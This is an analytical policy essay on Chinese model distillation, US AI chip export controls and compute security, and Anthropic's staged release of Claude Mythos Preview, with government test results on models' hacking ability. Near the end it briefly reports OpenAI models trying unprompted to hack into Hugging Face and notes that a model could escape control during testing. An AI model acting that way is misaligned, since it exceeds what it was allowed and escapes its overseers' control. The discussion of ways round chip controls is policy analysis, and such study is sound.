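### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors. Fedasiuk's view is closer to theirs. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at a task, and he treats the work on "swarms" of cooperating AI agents as Moonshot's own. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. An assessment in Just Security is less generous, saying that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The two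 assessments are compatible, and neither supports the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy.

Judging roughly from Anthropic's figures, distillation can replace only a small part of pretraining. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 115 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of a pretraining run on 10 trillion. This comparison understates the value of the data, because a model learns far more from a frontier model's worked solution than from an average web page. But Moonshot would still have needed a base model good enough to learn from those solutions, and the chips to train it.

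In the autumn of 2026, American companies made their models harder to distil, which gave a rough test of how much distillation mattered. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the safeguards were part of the reason. Another source said they had slowed Moonshot as well. If these anonymous accounts are right, distillation had been a real help to both companies. On 23 November, however, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It claims that a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size. There is only the company's word for this, but engineering can produce such gains without a stronger model to distil from.

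Hardware is the only factor whose effect anyone has estimated in numbers. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person with knowledge of its operations said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost that access entirely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation have a nearer-term effect because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases, while a shortage of computing affects the pretraining of flagships.

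The contribution of published methods is the hardest to isolate because every competent developer has them. They help explain why so many companies are close to the frontier, but not why one follower is ahead of another. Giving each factor a percentage would be misleading because the factors depend on one another: a teacher model's answers are of little use without a strong base model, and nobody can train a strong base model without chips. The evidence suggests that distillation shortens post-training and saves money, while hardware limits how often a company can produce a new flagship.

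### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score on its capabilities index, but does not try to explain the lag. The lag has averaged four months in 2026, up from about three months before late 2025. K3 is consistent with this pattern, since it has overtaken some leading closed models but trails the newest.

A change of one month is small for an average that depends on a few releases. Tuning to popular tests makes the lag look shorter than it is, and so does counting from a closed model's release, because the developer may have used the model internally for months before then. But a general index may overstate the lag for a narrow skill in which open models happen to be strong, and it is no substitute for directly measuring a dangerous ability such as hacking.

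Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a company releases a flagship every *T* months, its newest model is *T*/2 months old on average. If Moonshot's interval went from six months to twelve, the average would rise from three months to six. Other open-weight developers would fill some of the gap, so the lag of the whole field would grow by less. Chan expects the distance from leading American models to grow in the near term. Any such effect would appear mostly in models released from 2027 onwards.

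### A ban, customer checks or sanctions

The broadest demand, a ban on distilling other companies' models, is not credible as a general prohibition. Fedasiuk argues that nobody could enforce it, since anyone with access to a model's output, including a paying customer, can turn it into training data. The ban would not control any scarce input, and it would have to bind every customer. Lawful and unlawful purchases could look identical, and the breach itself would take place inside a company's private training run. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) says that neither American nor Chinese law has a clear, usable definition of distillation. A ban would also restrict American developers. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers in July not to confuse legitimate methods with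 unauthorised collection, and in August Meta advertised its use of distillation when it released its open-weight Muse Glimmer.

Customer checks are easier to enforce because they control access to a provider's servers, and only a few companies run frontier models. The three agencies advise providers to look for abnormal accounts and patterns of use, to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and to share what they learn with other model companies, cloud firms and resellers. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected might get worse service and never find out.

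Much of this is already happening, although no law requires it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed government agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit the history of a conversation and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

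The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that such measures have some effect, but developers can turn to whichever provider is least careful. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to use, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, one of Reuters' sources said. A legal duty on all providers would reduce this problem, but it could not stop distillation from open-weight models, which have no customer accounts to check. Customer checks can therefore protect only the capabilities that open-weight models lack, and at the present lag an open-weight model reaches the same general level about four months later. The checks are a reasonable way to lengthen the adaptation buffer, but they would do little to keep any fixed capability scarce.

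Fedasiuk wants the government to sanction industrial-scale fraud rather than target distillation itself, and he argues that Washington already has the legal tools to do so. The government would have to show that a company used false identities or evaded restrictions, which is easier to define than improper distillation. The agencies and Anthropic have together named fewer than ten companies, and providers' account records could supply the evidence. This is the most enforceable of the demands for government action, though the published evidence against particular companies would need to be much better.

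However, sanctions come after the distillation and cannot recall weights that a company has already published. They deter a company only as far as it needs American goods, foreign data centres or overseas customers. Moonshot is exposed for that reason, while a company that trains on Huawei's chips and sells mainly in China has less to lose. Chinese cooperation would help, but there has been little so far. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

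The US government has so far mostly threatened to act. Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions were "on the table", along with additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation, and in mid-November the Commerce Department responded to Reuters' questions by referring to earlier statements. A licensing rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres did take effect on 19 November, but it applies whether or not a company has distilled anything.

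## United States controls on AI chips

The United States has issued a series of export controls on AI chips since October 2022. The latest, a rule on overseas data centres, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, administers the controls. When BIS revised the early rules, it said they were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. Some advocates of nonproliferation hope that controlling chips could also keep dangerous AI out of many hands, if chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium and a government can account for them.

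### A narrow supply chain

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training or running a model. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its processors. Printing the finest patterns on advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to avoid delaying it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

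US export law applies to the foreign companies in this chain through the "foreign direct product" rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product that never enters the United States can still fall under the law because its maker used American designs, software or equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended the principle to foreign chipmaking tools if they contain any American circuit, and told exporters to presume that they all do. The same package, announced in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), also restricted high-bandwidth memory, whereas earlier rules had concentrated on processors.

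Finished chips are easy to count because they leave a few factories as separate items with serial numbers, whereas inspectors at a plutonium plant must estimate how much material is stuck in the pipes. Frontier training also takes tens of thousands of chips at one site or a few linked sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia model announced in 2022 and often used as a yardstick, draws well over 100 megawatts and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

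### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Separated plutonium has few buyers, but companies buy millions of AI chips to recommend videos, forecast the weather, search for drugs and answer customers' questions. A seller cannot tell from an order what the buyer will eventually train.

People can also use a chip without possessing it. A developer in Beijing can rent a cluster in Malaysia and train a model on it over the internet, whereas a state cannot build a bomb with plutonium held in another country's vault. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

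Each generation of chips also does more than the last, so a simple count soon misleads. BIS therefore measures "total processing performance", or TPP:

*TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × length of the numbers (bits)*

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but the TPP stays the same. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. TPP can be used to compare different chips, but it doesn't measure gains in algorithmic efficiency.

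### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rules restricted advanced chips and the tools for making them, but not older types of chip. The rules were unilateral, and Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) warned that their long-term effect would depend on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023.

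The 2022 limit depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia quickly adapted by selling versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with modest processing power but plenty of memory bandwidth, which suits it to running models.

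In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let the United States and 18 allies buy without limit and presumed that BIS would refuse licences for China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A separate exemption allowed up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

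The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026, which also removed the control on weights. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, and Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that it was still the best chip China could buy under licence on 20 November 2026.

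### The rule on foreign data centres

The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, closes much of the gap that renting had left. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency takes comments until 19 January 2027. Under its main test, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

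Several provisions deal with obvious ways round this:

- An operator cannot split a cluster between sites, because capacity at "linked" data centres counts together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites are linked if a network lets them work as one pool.
- A Chinese company cannot simply use a foreign intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.
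- An operator that changes customers after delivery needs permission for the new use, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
- Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Because much ordinary business depends on the same chips, computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if someone reports it to BIS. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert the chips. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on what it shipped, how much, when and to whom.

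Those reports are a small step towards nuclear-style accounting, but most of the rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. A supplier must obtain records of the data centre's checks on who owns and controls its customers. If the centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. This puts the burden on companies with something to lose, though a well-disguised shell company could still pass the checks. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which might help a little by letting investigators compare a centre's recorded chips with the electricity it uses.

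The rule also has a legal weakness. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of it without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the agency power over cloud computing. BIS had itself argued for the bill, and the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

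### What a developer can do with 12 million TPP

The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP (total processing performance) equals about 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the equivalent at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures are consistent, since 12 million TPP is about 760 chips at the 15,800 TPP of an H100 or H200, and about 333 chips at the B200's 36,000.

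How long such a cluster needs for a training run depends on its utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice:

*days = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)*

At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²² a day. The Diffusion Rule's limits are a useful comparison, although they applied to shipments rather than rented computing.

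| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s | Days for 10²⁴ FLOP | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access for Chinese companies without a licence (2026) | 12 million | 750 | 39 | 390 |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly exemption for one recipient | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 17 | 172 |
| Diffusion Rule, default allocation for one country | 790 million | 50,000 | 0.6 | 6 |

The new limit is strict for frontier training. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run in 2025, would take 750 H100s more than fifty years. GPT-4's original training run would take them over two years.

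A cluster of 750 chips is enough to train models at older levels of ability. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. That would take 750 H800s about five months. By July 2025, a model at GPT-4's level needed a little over 10²³ FLOP, if the estimated trend in training compute is right, and the same cluster could have finished it in under a week. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, using all 750 chips for 39 days would cost about $1.4 million.

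A Chinese company can also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. If it joined them for a single training run, they would probably count as linked, but it could divide other work between them, such as running small experiments, generating training data or serving customers.

### Smuggling, shortage and the short lag

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A range that wide would be useless for nuclear material accounting. Even the low estimate of 10,000 is about thirteen times the number of H100s that a Chinese company may now rent at one site without a licence.

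Prosecutors have caught some large shipments. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. This was only one case, but it was small compared with the median estimate of chips smuggled in a single year, so most smugglers may be getting through.

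Chinese factories supply a growing number of chips, though how many is disputed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside analysts put the number much higher. A low figure helped Kessler defend the controls, while a high one helps those who want to sell more American chips to China. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. If they turn it into a production tool, they will have removed the most important chokepoint in the supply chain.

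Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Companies may have reasons to exaggerate such complaints, but Moonshot also refused new users after launching Kimi K3. This is better evidence of a shortage, because few businesses would turn away customers to make a political point.

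Yet Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Beijing may be willing to accept a shortage now to give Huawei a market. Until November, Chinese companies could also rent newer chips overseas, which made the H200 less attractive. Weak demand for the H200 is therefore poor evidence that China has enough computing power.

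The strongest evidence against the controls is the four-month lag of open-weight models, since Chinese companies release many of the best ones. Four years of restrictions have not stopped Chinese developers from training strong models. The controls may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them, and developers made up for scarce chips with smuggling, foreign rentals, distillation and better algorithms. The lag also measures only when a company can produce one good model. Moonshot's troubles suggest that a shortage most affects how many people a company can serve, how many experiments it can run and how soon it can train the next model.

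### Compute security and location checks

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a stricter system with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under this system, which they call "compute security", governments would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Their main concern is terrorists and other rogue actors. They also hope that China would guard its own chips for the same reason the United States wanted Russia to guard its fissile material after the Soviet collapse.

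Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip later applications if they reported each resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Satellites would be used to look for undeclared sites. Someone would also have to verify that chips declared broken or obsolete were destroyed rather than resold.

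Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose adding functions to the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. A chip could report its location, need a regularly renewed cryptographic permit to keep working, or connect only to approved chips. These functions are less drastic than building chips that cannot train models at all.

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange:

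*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A server can set a limit on how far away a chip can be by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a smuggler would have to extract its key to make it seem closer. The method is too coarse to tell Singapore from neighbouring Malaysia, though using several servers can narrow the area. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification on exported chips.

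Location checks would help most against smuggling in which a chip reaches a lawful buyer and then disappears. Investigators would learn which chip had moved, or at least which one had stopped responding, and could question its last registered owner. The checks depend on firmware that an owner with physical possession may try to alter, and they don't cover chips already in use unless the owners install an update. They also wouldn't stop a Beijing company from renting a chip in Malaysia through a front company, because the chip would pass every location test. Checks on customers would therefore still be necessary.

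### How far down the controls would have to reach

The case for compute security depends heavily on the link between compute and ability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their combined test results. This supports controls on large clusters, because a developer with far less compute will usually have a weaker model than the leaders of the time. But the correlation does not show that a particular dangerous ability will always need a large cluster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge part of this problem when they say that the public release of weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. No licensing system would detect the few chips that a group needs to run downloaded weights.

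A critic who advised the US government on chip export controls argues that strict control of chips, unlike control of uranium, would be draconian. In large quantities uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can keep it out of bombs without monitoring anyone who uses electricity. Chips are a general-purpose technology, so strict controls would have to monitor the people who use them. The critic spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the excessively risky uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He also fears that whoever ran such a system would have enormous power, which a government could use to make authoritarian rule permanent. He thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. He still supports some export controls and customer checks.

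The objection is weaker against the existing American rules, which apply to advanced chips and to companies that buy or rent them in bulk. At $30,000 each, 750 H100s cost more than $20 million, and an ordinary user never comes near the limit. The objection is much stronger against an attempt to deny a fixed capability to small groups. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 750 H100s and 39 days to train today. If efficiency triples each year, about 28 H100s could do the same training in the same time after three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor universities, hospitals and small businesses, as well as old chips sold off by larger companies.

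Chip controls are a credible way to limit who trains frontier models, though evidence from China suggests that they are better at delaying flagship models and reducing their number than at preventing them. A few chipmakers and a larger number of data-centre operators must comply, and one smuggled shipment does not defeat the controls. How long the controls remain effective depends mainly on Chinese chip manufacturing and on what Washington allows companies to sell. In an interview reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would be consistent with limiting who trains at the frontier, since American companies would keep the newest hardware. It would make little sense as a way to keep China from reaching a fixed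 level of capability, because the same chips will be able to train more capable models by then than they can now.

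## Claude Mythos and the delay of wide release

Anthropic tried staged release in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers. Staged release is a much more modest demand than permanent denial, since it assumes that others will eventually have the same ability. Its value depends on how many months defenders get and how much they can repair in that time.

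### What Mythos Preview could do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In the simpler kind, called capture-the-flag, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

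A real intrusion combines many such steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines on which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). That version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system.

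Nobody defended these networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Sceptics of Anthropic's warnings, whose case Epoch AI has examined, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence that the ability is harmless, because the public versions of American closed models have safeguards that AISI switches off for its tests.

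### Who received it and what they repaired

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Cloudflare and Cisco, received Mythos Preview first. In June, the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

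Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its published figures for each stage of that work show how much slower fixing flaws is than finding them.

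| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws whose severity the checkers confirmed | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

If the unchecked suspected flaws are real as often as the checked ones were, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The 75 patches were 14 per cent of the flaws reported and about 2 per cent of that estimated total. Anthropic says the number of patches was low partly because most maintainers were still within the 90 days for which the industry usually keeps a new flaw confidential, and some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. But a serious flaw also took two weeks to patch on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked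 Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code are quicker. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the programme a "fantastic PR move". He finds it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until users have installed the patch. Schneier's last point is harder to assess. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was ahead in April, but they mostly measure the ability to carry out an attack, not the ability to find errors in a large body of code. The success with Opus 4.7 suggests that defenders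 could have done a good part of this work without Mythos.

### How long the delay lasted

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It covers two models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, the testers looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

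AISI tested the models on 70 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

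The headline range understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was new. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them and because a model may stall there through poor planning rather than poor hacking. Only 8 of the 70 shorter tasks were at expert level. On the other hand, the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and probably underestimated them slightly. AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

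AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6 and well below the 22 steps that Mythos Preview completed in April.

The gap was wider in a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it for 20 flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it has since released them.

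The length of the delay therefore depends on what one counts as its end.

| Event | Date | Time since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Another closed model, GPT-5.5, shows comparable ability | April 2026 | a few weeks at most |
| Four publicly released closed models have finished The Last Ones | by 23 July 2026 | 15 weeks or less |
| An open-weight model, Kimi K3, can finish it occasionally | weights due 27 July 2026 | about 16 weeks |
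| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview | not established by December 2026 | more than 16 weeks |

AISI's range implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which means December 2026 at the earliest. Chinese developers have released more models since K3, but without a comparable official test, it is unclear whether any has caught up.

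Anthropic's decision caused only part of the delay, since Moonshot would have needed time to improve its models anyway. Holding Mythos Preview back prevented criminals from misusing it directly, and may have slowed imitators because they could not distil it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain little of this skill. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on K3 having learned a great deal from Claude, which is unproven.

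A demand for staged release controls access to a developer's servers. A breach is easy to see because a company can hardly release a model in secret, though theft of the weights would be much harder to notice. A government could enforce a delay against the few companies under its jurisdiction, but the delay stops being effective when a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Lawmakers can renew the demand for each new frontier model, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed compute threshold does.

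### Toner's case for buying time

Helen Toner made the general argument for such delays in 2025, a year before anyone could test it on Mythos. She was responding to a common line of reasoning among people who worry about AI. They expect AI to become very good at programming and science, which will make it easier to attack power grids or create new diseases. They think enough people want to do such things that some will try, that existing defences cannot reliably stop them, and that one success might kill millions. They usually conclude that governments must permanently deny most people access to such models.

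Toner accepts everything except the conclusion, which she rejects because of the falling cost of any fixed capability. She is equally critical of supporters of open-weight models who think that this settles the matter, because the danger of attacks would still be there. Her alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer:

*adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning*

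Policy can lengthen the buffer between warning and wide availability. Staged release and limited export controls delay wide availability, while better forecasting provides an earlier warning without restricting anyone. If wide availability began with K3's weights in late July, defenders had about 16 weeks after the warning on 7 April. A convincing forecast in early January would have given them about 29. Testing programmes such as AISI's are therefore worth funding even where no law limits what a company may release.

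Some people argue that access to the frontier matters most because defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this approach will work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one part of adaptation. The Glasswing figures support her caution, since a better model found flaws faster than people could repair them and so did not by itself make anyone safe.

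She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation privately have modest aims. When she presses them, they often turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent Chinese theft, and give defenders time. They may also fear an AI takeover more than they fear terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She thinks they would be more credible if they argued for what they actually want. The experience with Mythos suggests that even a delay that short would be ambitious, because it would require the cooperation of companies such as Moonshot.

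Toner leaves AI takeover out of her argument because people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse, but no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Delaying public release may also be irrelevant to that risk, since a model can escape control while its developer is still testing it. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who mainly worry about takeover therefore need a different demand, aimed at what developers train and how they contain it.

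### Reducing the harm from capabilities that spread

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and their co-authors had made a similar case in 2024, when the best models could barely manage AISI's beginner-level hacking tasks. They distinguished measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who has them from adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread. Staged release is a measure of the first kind, meant to leave time for adaptation.

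"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation by the point at which it interrupts an attack, such as an attempt to shut down a power grid. "Avoidance" makes the attempt less likely, for example through international agreements to prosecute the attackers. "Defence" makes it less likely to succeed, and includes AI tools that look for intruders. "Remedy" limits the damage afterwards, with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. Patching covers only part of the problem, because a utility that can restore power within hours is safer even if it has missed a flaw.

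Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, go further and argue that this sort of resilience should be the main response to misuse. They worry about what they call extraordinary interventions, which they identify by three features: the government acts on harms it only anticipates, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal legislative process. A legal duty to delay a model like Mythos would have the first two features, but not the third if a legislature passed it. They accept that mild measures, such as voluntary testing before release, can give defenders more time, but they fear that a government determined to prevent the spread altogether would need ever more control over what companies and researchers may publish, including restrictions on open weights.

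Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated bug-finding. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, recalling that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They still conclude that society coped by improving its software and paying people to report flaws, without restricting access to computers.

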